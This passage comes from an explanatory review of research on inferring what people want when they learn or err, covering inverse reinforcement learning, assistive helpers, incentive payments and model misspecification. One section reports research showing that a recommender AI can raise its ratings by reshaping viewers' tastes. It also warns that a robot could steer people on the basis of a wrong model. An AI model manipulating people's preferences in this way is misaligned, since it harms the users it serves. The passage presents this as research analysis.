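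In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues tested a helper that teaches. Participants used hand gestures to steer a robot arm that drifted to one side. The helper saw the arm's position and the person's commands, and each movement was an equal mix of the person's command and the helper's.

To give the helper a model of how people learn, Tian and colleagues recorded 12 people learning to steer the arm. They assumed that each command was close to the best one given what the person believed about the arm at that moment, and trained a neural network to predict how these beliefs changed after each movement. The helper used the network to plan movements that would bring the person's beliefs closer to the truth while interfering as little as possible. Unlike Chan and colleagues' helper, it had the right answer from the start, because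 it had an accurate model of how the arm moved.

The assistance taught people by exaggerating the drift at first, which made it easier to notice. In a test with ten other people, all with technical backgrounds, commands were significantly closer to optimal with this help than without it. The participants did not notice any improvement in their control or understanding of the arm, possibly because each run lasted only about a minute. The measurements came from the assisted runs, so they do not show whether the skill lasted.

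### Paying people to reveal their preferences

An observer can also influence choices by paying for them. The commuter described earlier always takes the train. That record is consistent with the train being worth 1 and the bus and cycling being worth 0, but also with all three being worth 1/3. A city that could pay the commuter to take the bus or cycle could distinguish the two cases.

According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, the obvious method of raising the payment for the bus until the commuter switches does not work with no-regret learners. Their choices depend on the whole history, so the commuter might take the bus today because of last month's payment. In this literature, the party that pays is called the principal and those it pays are called agents.

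Zhang and colleagues' principal sees the probability of each action and starts by paying 1 for every option. After each round it lowers the payments for the options the agent favoured and raises the others, so that the total stays the same. In effect it plays a game in which it tries to keep the agent's combined value and payment as low as possible. The only stable outcome is one where every option is equally attractive, so the average payments settle at

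payment = 1 − (value − average value)

If only the train has value, the payments approach 1/3 for the train and 4/3 for each alternative. If all three options are equally good, the payments stay at 1. The principal therefore recovers every difference in value, though not a constant added to all the values. It does so without knowing the learning algorithm, even if the agent does not yet know its own values.

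Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this rate cannot be improved. The minimum total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds required. With several agents, the principal studies one agent's values while sending private signals and paying the others to choose specific actions. Once it knows everyone's values, it can use payments to steer the group towards the outcome it prefers.

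The method assumes that the agent's regret stays low even as the payments change. A greedy diner doesn't meet this condition, and neither would a commuter who ignored the payments out of habit.

In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the agents already know their own costs and respond with an equilibrium rather than learning over time. The planner sees their responses and sets a charge or subsidy for each unit of an agent's action, like a toll per kilometre. It alternates between random incentives, which reveal the agents' costs, and the incentives that look best so far. It can use random incentives less often over time, needing only about √t log t of them in t rounds, up to a constant. When the agents' true costs did not fit the planner's model, the error in its incentives stopped falling before it reached zero.

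*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) studies a principal and agents who are all learning. It also describes a danger in earlier work, that an agent may deliberately mislead the principal. If the commuter realises that refusing the bus raises the payment for taking it, they have a reason to refuse even if they like the bus. *Learning to Lead* (2025) allows for such an agent, who plans ahead and has private information.

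The table compares what each helper or principal sees and controls. None of them sees how much reward the person receives.

| Work | Sees | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Suggestions and pulls | Which arm to pull |
| Koller and colleagues | Suggestions, pulls and a label for each outcome | Which arm to pull |
| Tian and colleagues | The robot's state and the person's commands | Half of each movement |
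| Zhang and colleagues | The probability of each action | Payments and private signals |
| Vasileiou and colleagues | The agents' responses | A charge or subsidy per unit of action |
| *Learning to Lead* | Its own rewards, but not the agent's | A contract, incentive scheme or policy |

### Could the helper change what the person wants?

A helper that chooses someone's experiences may change their preferences instead of helping them discover what they already prefer. Suppose a viewer values each comedy at 1 and each thriller at 0.5. A film service shows them 50 thrillers, after which they value each thriller at 1.5, and then shows them 50 more. The 100 thrillers were worth 50 by the viewer's original tastes, half as much as 100 comedies, but 150 by their new tastes. Whether the service helped therefore depends on which tastes we use to judge it.

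*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models cases in which a person's reward function can change and the AI system can influence it. It shows that existing methods for aligning AI systems with people's preferences may reward questionable influence. For example, a film service that aims for the highest ratings can succeed by changing viewers' tastes to suit the films it has.

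Chan and colleagues' model avoids this objection because the true rewards never change in it. The helper can affect only what the person believes about them, and more experience brings those beliefs closer to the truth. But the helper cannot tell from a viewer's choices whether the viewer already liked thrillers and found that out, or came to like them. Chan and colleagues also trained their helpers with the true rewards of simulated people. A service for real viewers would have to train on clicks or ratings, which can rise because the viewer's tastes have changed.

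Another reply is that influence is unavoidable. Tian and colleagues point out that a robot's actions are part of a person's experience whether or not the robot plans for it. A waiter who leaves the diner alone after one bad serving of B affects the diner's beliefs by letting a false one last. This is a good argument against treating inaction as neutral, but it does not show which kinds of influence are acceptable.

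Influence is easier to defend when it corrects a mistake about facts. In one of Tian and colleagues' simulations, a person steers an object towards one of three trays without noticing that only one has room. The robot's objective is only to complete the task with little interference, but it pushes hard at the start because changing the person's mind early saves effort later. The person would probably approve, since they wanted the object to fit in the tray. Tian and colleagues note that we could see the person's underlying preference as fixed and only the subgoal as changing.

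But Tian and colleagues assume that the robot's information is better than the person's, and the same planning would influence the person just as effectively if the robot were wrong about the trays. They warn that if people have a bias the model leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the network may get how they learn wrong and lead the robot to influence them in unintended ways. When the facts are simple, the robot could avoid much of the risk by stating them, for example by telling the person that the other trays are full.

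A rule is harder to find when tastes really change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each may allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. A film service could at least show every genre equally often at first, as Chan and colleagues' trained helper did with its arms, and then let viewers choose. That would stop it from favouring the genre it profits from most. But if people come to like whatever they see often, even equal exposure would change their tastes.

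## What if the person is not learning but consistently mistaken?

An observer can often infer what a consistently mistaken person wants if it knows what kind of mistake they make. Otherwise it will probably take the mistake for a preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit. A model that assumes near-optimal choice could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value. The Boltzmann model does not help, because it assumes independent errors and this person makes the same one every day.

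Several models treat the person's mistakes as a specific, lasting error rather than as independent errors. Each needs some extra assumption or data, because behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish the error from the reward.

### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues describe a demonstrator by a reward function, a set of beliefs about the world, a way of discounting the future, and a level of randomness. The demonstrator still chooses by the Boltzmann formula, but calculates expected reward from beliefs that may be false. Some demonstrators also divide a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures their impatience. This hyperbolic discounting can reverse a person's preferences as a reward gets closer.

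Suppose k is 1 and someone is walking to a vegetarian café past a doughnut shop. A doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, and the café meal is worth 6 on arrival and another 6 one step later. When the shop is six steps away and the café nine, the doughnut's discounted value is 0.43 (10/7 − 8/8) and the meal's is 1.15 (6/10 + 6/11). At the shop door, the doughnut's discounted value is 6 and the meal's is only 2.7. The person sets out for the café and ends up with a doughnut, although without discounting the meal is worth 12 and the doughnut 2.

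Evans and colleagues call this person Naive because the person doesn't foresee their change of mind. A Sophisticated person has the same preferences but expects to give in, so they take a longer route that avoids the shop.

The observer considers every combination of reward, beliefs, discounting and randomness on a grid of values, and uses Bayes' theorem to find which combinations best explain the route. In one test, the same demonstrator made three trips, choosing doughnuts twice and the café once. The observer gave a probability of 0.59 that the demonstrator preferred the café, because the demonstrator had taken the longer route there. An observer without a model of temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as random.

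Evans and colleagues also showed the trips to 50 people, and 27 thought that the demonstrator preferred the café. The researchers present this as agreement with the model, but it is hardly different from an even split. A separate experiment with 120 people supports the model better. These participants knew that the demonstrator had accurate beliefs, and had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of a stop for doughnuts, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible explanation of the long route.

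Without that background, explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences did better than those based on temptation. Someone who took the long route might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The observer therefore needs trips in which the temptation varies, or separate evidence about what the person knew. Even then, its answer depends on its prior, and the 0.59 rises if that prior makes very random choices less likely. The demonstrators were invented, so these experiments compare the model with human judgement, not with anyone's actual preferences.

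### A wrong idea of how actions work

A sailor turns a boat left by pushing the tiller right. A beginner who wants to reach a buoy on the left may push the tiller left and sail away from the buoy. An observer that assumes the beginner understands tillers will conclude that the beginner wanted to go right.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that such a person chooses well for the world as they imagine it. The person follows the Boltzmann formula, but their Q-values average over the next states they expect, which may differ from the ones that would actually follow. The observer first watches the person attempt tasks with known rewards and finds the beliefs that best explain their actions. It then keeps those beliefs fixed and infers the reward in a new task.

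One known task is not enough to work out what the person believes. If the observer knows only that the beginner was aiming for the left buoy, it could explain every push by assuming the beginner thinks all pushes turn the boat left. A second task with a buoy on the right rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried a prior that keeps the person's beliefs close to the truth by assuming that the person expects each action to do what some available action really does. This improved accuracy in some cases but not others.

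One experiment tested reward inference on a simulated user whose direction keys were scrambled on a seven-by-seven grid. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the reward, but it succeeded once it used the user's beliefs, estimated from the known tasks. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The estimated beliefs matched a slower game with weaker forces. A program used them to work out where a player expected the craft to go, then fired the thrusters that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully on significantly more attempts and crashed less often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions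 rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The help worked, but this does not prove that the players had false beliefs. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know how something works and still plan with a simpler model of it because the full one is too hard to use. The study also did not use its estimates of the players' beliefs to recover an unknown reward.

### Plans that stop too early

Sometimes a person knows the rules and wants the right thing, but doesn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze in which each key opens one door and the goal is one of three gems. In one example, the demonstrator uses their only key on the first door towards the blue gem, without noticing that they will need more keys to reach it.

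A standard observer assumes that the demonstrator has worked out the whole maze. Wasting the key is a bad move whether the demonstrator wants the blue gem or the red gem behind a different door, so this observer learns little from it about which one they want. But wasting the key is a natural move towards the blue gem for a demonstrator who plans only a few moves ahead. If such a planner would waste the key with probability 0.5 when aiming for blue and 0.05 when aiming for red, seeing the move multiplies the odds in favour of blue by 10.

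Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model planning as a search that stops after a random number of positions, with an average limit of 38 in their main tests. The demonstrator follows the best partial plan found so far, then searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. It extends the plans as the demonstrator moves and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the moves.

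They compared this observer with two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The first estimated Q-values from randomly sampled states. The second was given the states the demonstrators would visit, information no real observer could have in advance. The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the demonstration.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Standard, random states | Standard, states given |
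|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The large differences in the last three rows arise mostly because the first standard observer could not calculate reliable values for so many states. With that problem removed, the standard observer ended up ahead of the limited planner in all four tasks. After a quarter of the demonstration, however, the limited planner ranked the true goal first more often in every task except the server attacks.

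The limited planner's inferences were also closer to people's. Eight people judged the goals in ten demonstrations, six of which contained poor or failed plans. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited planner's inferences and at 0.51 with those of the standard observer that was given the states. When five people supplied the demonstrations, the limited planner found the true goal in 79 per cent of gem mazes and 73 per cent of word puzzles, again after three quarters of the moves.

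These results depend on the observer having a short list of possible goals. If any reward function were allowed, the observer could explain the wasted key by supposing that the demonstrator liked opening doors.

### Habits

People may also repeat a mistake simply because they made it before. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. The Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones.

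Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of π)

Good policies are more probable, but the person sticks with whichever one they have. The observer starts with this distribution over policies and updates it after each action.

In a simple version, the person has one of two habits, taking either route A or route B on 95 per cent of days. Suppose B is better by 1 and β is 2. The expected rewards of the habits differ by 0.9 per day, so before seeing any choices the observer favours the B habit by e^1.8, or about 6 to 1. After the observer sees the person take route A once, the A habit is about three times as likely as the B habit. After four days of route A, the observer is almost certain that the person has the A habit and predicts route A with probability 0.95. The Boltzmann model predicts route A with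 probability 0.12 every morning.

The choice of model also matters when the observer does not know which route is better. An observer that starts with even odds and uses the Boltzmann model multiplies the odds in favour of A by 7.4 each day, reaching nearly 3,000 to 1 after four days. With the habit model, the odds never rise above about 6 to 1, because repetition shows only that the person has a habit, which may be a bad one.

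Laidlaw and Dragan tested the models' predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. The Boltzmann model predicted no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. The policy model did almost as well as a program trained on other people's games, though it had less than three minutes of data from the current player. The Boltzmann model failed partly because players often stood still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out those moments, its predictions improved but remained worse than the policy model's.

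The observer knew the reward in all of these tests. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better reward inference, but did not test this. They suggest learning an unknown reward from the person's behaviour in other environments, where the person may not have the same habits.

### Several demonstrators with known limits

An observer can also do without a model of the mistake if it knows how much the mistake can reduce the demonstrator's reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the observer watches one optimal demonstrator and several worse ones, and knows a limit ξ on how far each worse one's total reward falls below the optimal one's. A racing team, for example, may have recordings of professionals, test drivers and trainees.

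Suppose a professional always brakes late at a corner, and a test driver brakes early on half of the laps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted weights of all the laps sum to 10, and the laps with early braking account for 5 of that. If the test driver's total discounted reward is at most 1 below the professional's, early braking lowers the reward by at most 0.2 per lap. An observer who saw only the professional could conclude only that early braking is no better than late braking.

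If the test driver had braked early on only 5 per cent of laps, the same calculation would give a limit of 2 per lap, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The limit is useful only if the extra demonstrator behaves differently from the optimal one and still does nearly as well. Poiani and colleagues prove in general that each extra demonstrator sets a limit on the combined loss of reward from actions that this demonstrator takes and the optimal one never does.

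The set of possible rewards shrinks but always includes a flat reward, as in Kim and colleagues' method, which needs such limits but no optimal demonstrator. The observer also needs a source for ξ, and lap times would provide it only if the drivers cared about nothing but speed.

### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

A doctor who knew for certain which patients were having heart attacks would treat exactly those patients, so an observer couldn't tell how much the doctor disliked unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that an observer can learn more about such preferences from decisions made under uncertainty.

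Let c be the cost of treating someone who is well and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is ill. The best rule is to treat a patient when the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If a doctor starts treating at 20 per cent, c is 0.2, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The observer only has to find the threshold. To estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to see

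log(2/δ) / (p ε)

decisions, where p measures how common patients near the threshold are. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If every case is certain, p is zero and no number of decisions will do.

The same approach works for some lasting mistakes. Suppose a doctor whose threshold c is 0.2 ignores electrocardiograms. One patient has a 50 per cent risk, but only 15 per cent judging by blood pressure alone, so the doctor does not treat them. Another has a 10 per cent risk, but 25 per cent judging by blood pressure alone, so the doctor treats them. An observer that assumes the doctor uses all the information would conclude that c is above 0.5 and also at most 0.1, which is impossible. An observer that knows what the doctor ignores would place c between 0.15 and 0.25.

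In that case, Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions required follows the same formula as for an optimal doctor. If the observer does not know which information the doctor ignores, it can still recover c under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. They also show that if the observer knows only that the doctor's average loss is close to the minimum, several values of c remain possible even with unlimited data. This is consistent with Poiani and colleagues' result, where similar limits left a set of possible rewards.

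These theorems assume that the observer knows the true risks and that the doctor correctly judges the information they do use. If a doctor thought every risk was twice its real size and treated patients once the perceived risk reached 40 per cent, they would start treating at a real risk of 20 per cent. The observer would infer that the doctor considered a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor considered it 1.5 times as bad.

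### Telling a learner from someone with a fixed error

In a fixed model without memory, a person in a given state chooses with the same probabilities whatever happened to them before. Laidlaw and Dragan point this out for the Boltzmann model, and it remains true when the amount of error depends on the state, as in Lerner's *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024). A learner's choices depend on earlier outcomes, so an observer who can see those outcomes can compare the two explanations.

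Suppose an office has two coffee machines, and we record which one a person uses and whether it delivers. The table compares three models of the person:

- Fixed preference: they choose the left machine with the same probability every time.
- Habit: they repeat their last choice with the same probability, whether or not they got coffee.
- Learner: they repeat their last choice with probability 0.8 if they got coffee, and switch with probability 0.8 if they didn't.

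The first two models each use the probability that best fits this record, which happens to be 5/9 for both. The last three columns give the probability of each choice.

| | Machine | Coffee? | Fixed preference | Habit | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | No | – | – | – |
| 2 | Right | Yes | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Right | Yes | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Right | No | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
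| 5 | Left | Yes | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Left | Yes | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 7 | Left | Yes | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 8 | Left | No | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 9 | Right | Yes | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 10 | Left | Yes | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Product | | | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0336 |

The record is about 16 times as probable for the learner as for either of the others. If all three were equally likely at the start, the probability that the person is learning is now 89 per cent.

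The observer needs to see outcomes to tell a learner from someone with a habit. In the habit model, choices also depend on the past, but only on what the person chose before. If both machines had always worked, a learner and a person with a strong habit would both have repeated each choice with probability 0.8.

The test can also mislead. Suppose a machine fails after taking a person's last coin, and only the other machine takes cards. The person will switch because their state has changed: they have no coins left. They need not have learned anything. A gambler who thinks that a machine which has just failed is "due" to work also reacts to outcomes, but in the opposite direction to the learner and without ever improving. The test detects memory for outcomes, which a learner must have but some fixed errors also involve.

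A learner who reacts only weakly to outcomes is hard to distinguish from someone choosing at random. If the learner follows the latest outcome 80 per cent of the time, about 16 choices will typically give odds of 20 to 1 against random choice. If they follow it only 55 per cent of the time, it takes about 600.

### When a fixed error is slow learning

Someone who slowly corrects a false belief through experience is learning, but the error can seem constant to an observer who watches only briefly. Suppose a Lunar Lander player underestimates gravity and corrects 1 per cent of the remaining error after each game. After 45 games, 64 per cent of the error is left, and a model that assumes a constant belief may fit well enough. After 500 games, less than 1 per cent is left.

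Reddy and colleagues treated each player's beliefs as fixed after 9 to 18 practice games. But they varied whether people played with or without help first, in case players improved during the 45 games of each condition. Players tended to agree that they had improved over time when they had help, with an average rating of 5.83 out of 7, compared with 3.08 without it.

Evans and colleagues' model includes some learning, because a demonstrator who finds the noodle shop closed updates their beliefs and goes elsewhere. Their Naive demonstrator also has a false belief, that they will resist the doughnut shop when they reach it. A real person might learn after a few trips that they always give in, and start taking the longer route, even though they are just as impatient as before.

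Once the canteen diner has settled on A, they behave exactly like someone with a fixed false belief about B, and more records of the same kind cannot tell the two apart. A waiter who kept bringing B could distinguish them, because a learner who enjoyed most of those servings would start ordering B again.

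## How much does a wrong model of learning matter?

An observer that correctly assumes someone is learning will still rarely know exactly how they learn. How much this matters depends on what the observer gets wrong. In simulations, an observer could misjudge how a learner connects actions with later rewards and still infer a good deal, but help designed for the wrong kind of learner often did harm.

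### Linking actions to later rewards

Giles and Chan tested one such mistake with TD(λ), a family of learning rules that lie between Q-learning and direct evaluation. At the end of each trajectory, the learner moves its estimate for every action it took towards

target = reward + γ × [λ × (target at the next step) + (1 − λ) × (estimated value of the next state)]

Setting λ to 0 gives Q-learning, and setting it to 1 gives direct evaluation, which uses the rewards that actually followed.

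Suppose a hiker takes one of two paths and reaches a view worth 1. All the hiker's estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9 and β is 2. After the walk, the hiker values the path at 0.9 if λ = 1 and at 0.45 if λ = 0.5. If λ = 0, the value is still zero, because the hiker expected nothing from the viewpoint before getting there. The probabilities that the hiker takes the same path again are therefore 0.86, 0.71 and 0.5, respectively.

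If λ is really 0.5, a repeat should favour a view worth 1 over a view worth −1 by about 2.5 to 1. An observer that assumes λ = 1 would put the odds at 6 to 1, and one that assumes λ = 0 would learn nothing from the repeat. Neither would treat the repeat as evidence for the view worth −1.

Giles and Chan varied the true and assumed values of λ on their five-by-five grid, where each of the 25 candidate rewards started with a probability of 4 per cent. When the true value was 0.5, the average probability of the correct reward after 181 trajectories was at least 20 per cent for every assumed value from 0 to 0.8. This probability ended above 4 per cent for every combination of true and assumed values, and only the largest mismatches were about as harmful as treating the learner as stationary.

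A probability of 20 per cent is far from certainty. The observer was right about everything else, including β, the learner's initial estimates and how quickly each estimate changed. The experiment therefore shows that one error was tolerable, but it doesn't show that a rough model of learning is good enough in general.

### Help designed for a different learner

Chan and colleagues tested larger mistakes by pairing each of their trained helpers with every kind of learner. The table shows how much each helper changed the total reward over 50 rounds. Each column names the person they trained the helper for.

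| Actual person | Epsilon-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
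| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Near-optimal | +0.24 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.28 | −3.09 | +1.46 |

The helper trained for an epsilon-greedy learner improved the results of all four suboptimal learners, but epsilon-greedy learners gained only from that helper. Chan and colleagues say that the helper trained for the Gittins index hurt performance across the board, although it helped the learner using the upper credible limit.

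They also conclude that a wrong model of learning generally leads to lower regret than assuming a near-optimal person. This holds in 16 of the table's 20 pairings of a learner with a helper meant for a different learner. Three of the exceptions involve the Gittins helper, which did worse than the helper that assumes a near-optimal person when paired with win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling and the upper credible limit. The fourth is the win-stay-lose-shift helper paired with the upper credible limit. That helper probably treats a switch as a sign that the last choice had a poor result, but this learner also switches to arms it has rarely tried.

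Beating the near-optimal helper is a low standard, because that helper harmed four of the five learners. Only nine of the 20 mismatched helpers did better than no help. Small differences in the table also mean little, because imperfect training can change a figure by at least 0.4. In theory, no helper should do better than one trained for the right learner, but the Gittins learner lost 0.71 with its own helper and only 0.28 with the one trained for win-stay-lose-shift.

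In these tests, treating an expert as a learner was usually safer than treating a learner as an expert. Four of the five helpers designed for learners improved the near-optimal person's results. In Giles and Chan's grid, however, either mistake left the observer with almost no information about the reward.

The type of model also matters when a person's errors are fixed. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares observers that know a person's kind of irrationality with observers that always assume Boltzmann choice. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. For example, a short-sighted person may go to a small nearby reward without looking far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A Boltzmann observer would infer that the nearby reward was almost as large.

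### Why behaviour cannot supply the model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot infer both how someone learns and what they want from behaviour alone. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into a policy. A planner includes all of a person's reasoning and biases, and it can include learning if each state records the person's whole history.

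Consider the canteen diner who orders B, dislikes the first serving and eats A from then on. At least four combinations of planner and reward would explain this:

- The diner is a greedy learner who has had bad luck with B.
- The diner is rational and wants exactly what they order, which is B at the first meal and A afterwards.
- The diner doesn't care what they eat and follows a fixed routine.
- The diner dislikes exactly what they order, and always chooses what they like least.

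The last three explanations can be adapted to any behaviour. More observations would not rule them out, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An observer that can't exclude any reward function also has no safe way to help, because whatever it does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

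The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue as follows.

1. Any combination that explains the behaviour can also generate it, with a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward.
2. Given the behaviour, a few more instructions produce the diner who wants exactly what they order, the one who doesn't care and the one who always chooses badly.
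3. These three explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction. So someone who pursues their goals sensibly is about as simple to describe as someone who has the opposite goals and always works against them.

Armstrong and Mindermann expect that the explanation people would accept is longer, because it has to specify the size of each bias. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue this informally and leave it as a conjecture. The argument also depends on using a programming language in which the instructions above are short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length would not solve the problem.

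### The reply that people share assumptions

In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet, although he seems very confident. Two exactly opposite rewards could explain her call. She may trust the odds and want to win money. Or she may believe that Bob's confidence means he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win.

Most of us would try to tell the two rewards apart by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. This requires assuming that she would then choose the outcome she wants, but that modest assumption is enough.

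Armstrong and Mindermann accept this reply. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The hope is to find a minimal set of these assumptions and infer the rest from data. A learning model is one such assumption. If the observer assumes that the diner always orders the dish with the better average so far, only the first of the four explanations remains.

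### Which mismatches are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for when an observer with unlimited data can assume a wrong model without harm. The condition applies if the correct model would lead the observer to a reward equivalent to the true one. A wrong model is then harmless when the person behaves exactly as that wrong model predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one. Two rewards might count as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking only when they differ by shaping, by positive rescaling, or by changes that leave each action's average immediate reward the same.

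For example, assuming the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational expert is harmless, because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards.

This condition does not measure how serious a harmful mismatch is, so Skalse and Abate (2024) define a distance between rewards in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. To compute it, they remove the differences due to shaping and other harmless changes, scale both rewards to the same length, and take half the distance between the results. Suppose a viewer values a thriller at 2, a comedy at 1 and a documentary at 0. Doubling these values gives a distance of 0, swapping the values of comedies and documentaries gives 0.5, and reversing the whole order gives 1.

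Using this approach, Skalse and Abate conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". For example, suppose a viewer has a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. With the observer's discount factor, a reward of 89 for starting a series and −100 for finishing it the next evening adds up to 89 − 0.89 × 100 = 0, so the observer cannot distinguish it from no reward at all. With the viewer's own discount factor, the same reward makes the series worth 89 − 0.9 × 100 = −1.

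Multiplying both numbers by 100 would make the series worth −100. The observer could therefore conclude that a viewer who is indifferent to series strongly dislikes them. If the observer considered only rewards between −1 and 1, the error in this example would be at most about 0.01. An observer can make up for some uncertainty about the person by knowing more about which rewards are plausible.

Inferences about what a person wants can also go wrong if they are based on the wrong set of options. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work which found that this mistake can sometimes have catastrophic effects. It matters for learners because they may not know all their options yet. If a diner hasn't noticed that the canteen serves soup, not ordering it doesn't mean they rejected it.

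### When small model errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and those the model predicts. They represent the reward as one or more numbers and measure the squared error in those numbers.

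Hong and colleagues first show that an almost perfect model of a person can still lead to a wrong inference about what the person wants. Suppose someone likes low settings on a dial from 0 to 1 but also has an odd attraction to a tiny range of settings next to 1. If the range is narrow enough, a model that leaves out this attraction is almost perfect. But an observer that uses this model and sees only one choice, at 1, will infer that the person likes high settings. Hong and colleagues prove that, when actions are continuous, they can construct a similar person for any set of observations.

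They consider this unlikely in practice because the person's oddities have to match the recorded choices exactly. If the range in the example were 10⁻¹² wide and each setting in it got a billion times its usual weight, fewer than one choice in 1,000 would fall in that range.

Their second result limits the damage:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

Here c is larger when changing the reward affects choices more strongly. For a long record, the bound holds because no reward in the wrong model can explain the choices better, on average, than the process that produced them. This limits how much the observer can improve the fit by moving away from the true reward.

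Suppose a person with β = 2 chooses between two options whose values differ by at most 1. Then c is at least 0.42. If the model error is 0.01, the typical error in the estimated difference in value is at most about 0.22. Reducing the model error to a quarter would halve that limit.

The bound requires that if a person stops choosing an action as one outcome becomes more valuable, they don't return to it as the value rises further. This condition can fail. Suppose one route leads to a choice of two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ, and another leads to a prize worth 6. The person takes the first route when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer that sees them take it can't tell whether θ is below 4 or above 6, so a small error in the model could move its estimate from one range to the other.

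The bound also doesn't help when the model error is large. For the canteen diner who has settled on A, a Boltzmann model with β = 5 and the true average values gives A a probability of only 0.27 at each meal. The model error is then about 1.3, and the bound allows an error of 1.2 in the difference in value between the dishes. This rules nothing out, because the difference can only lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

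Hong and colleagues also tested simulated learners on Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. They stopped the demonstrators' training at different points. The observer assumed it was watching an expert, and the closer a demonstrator was to that expert, the smaller the error in the inferred position. But each demonstrator's policy stayed the same while the observer watched, so the test shows the effect of mistaking a beginner for an expert and doesn't cover beginners who improve during the observations.

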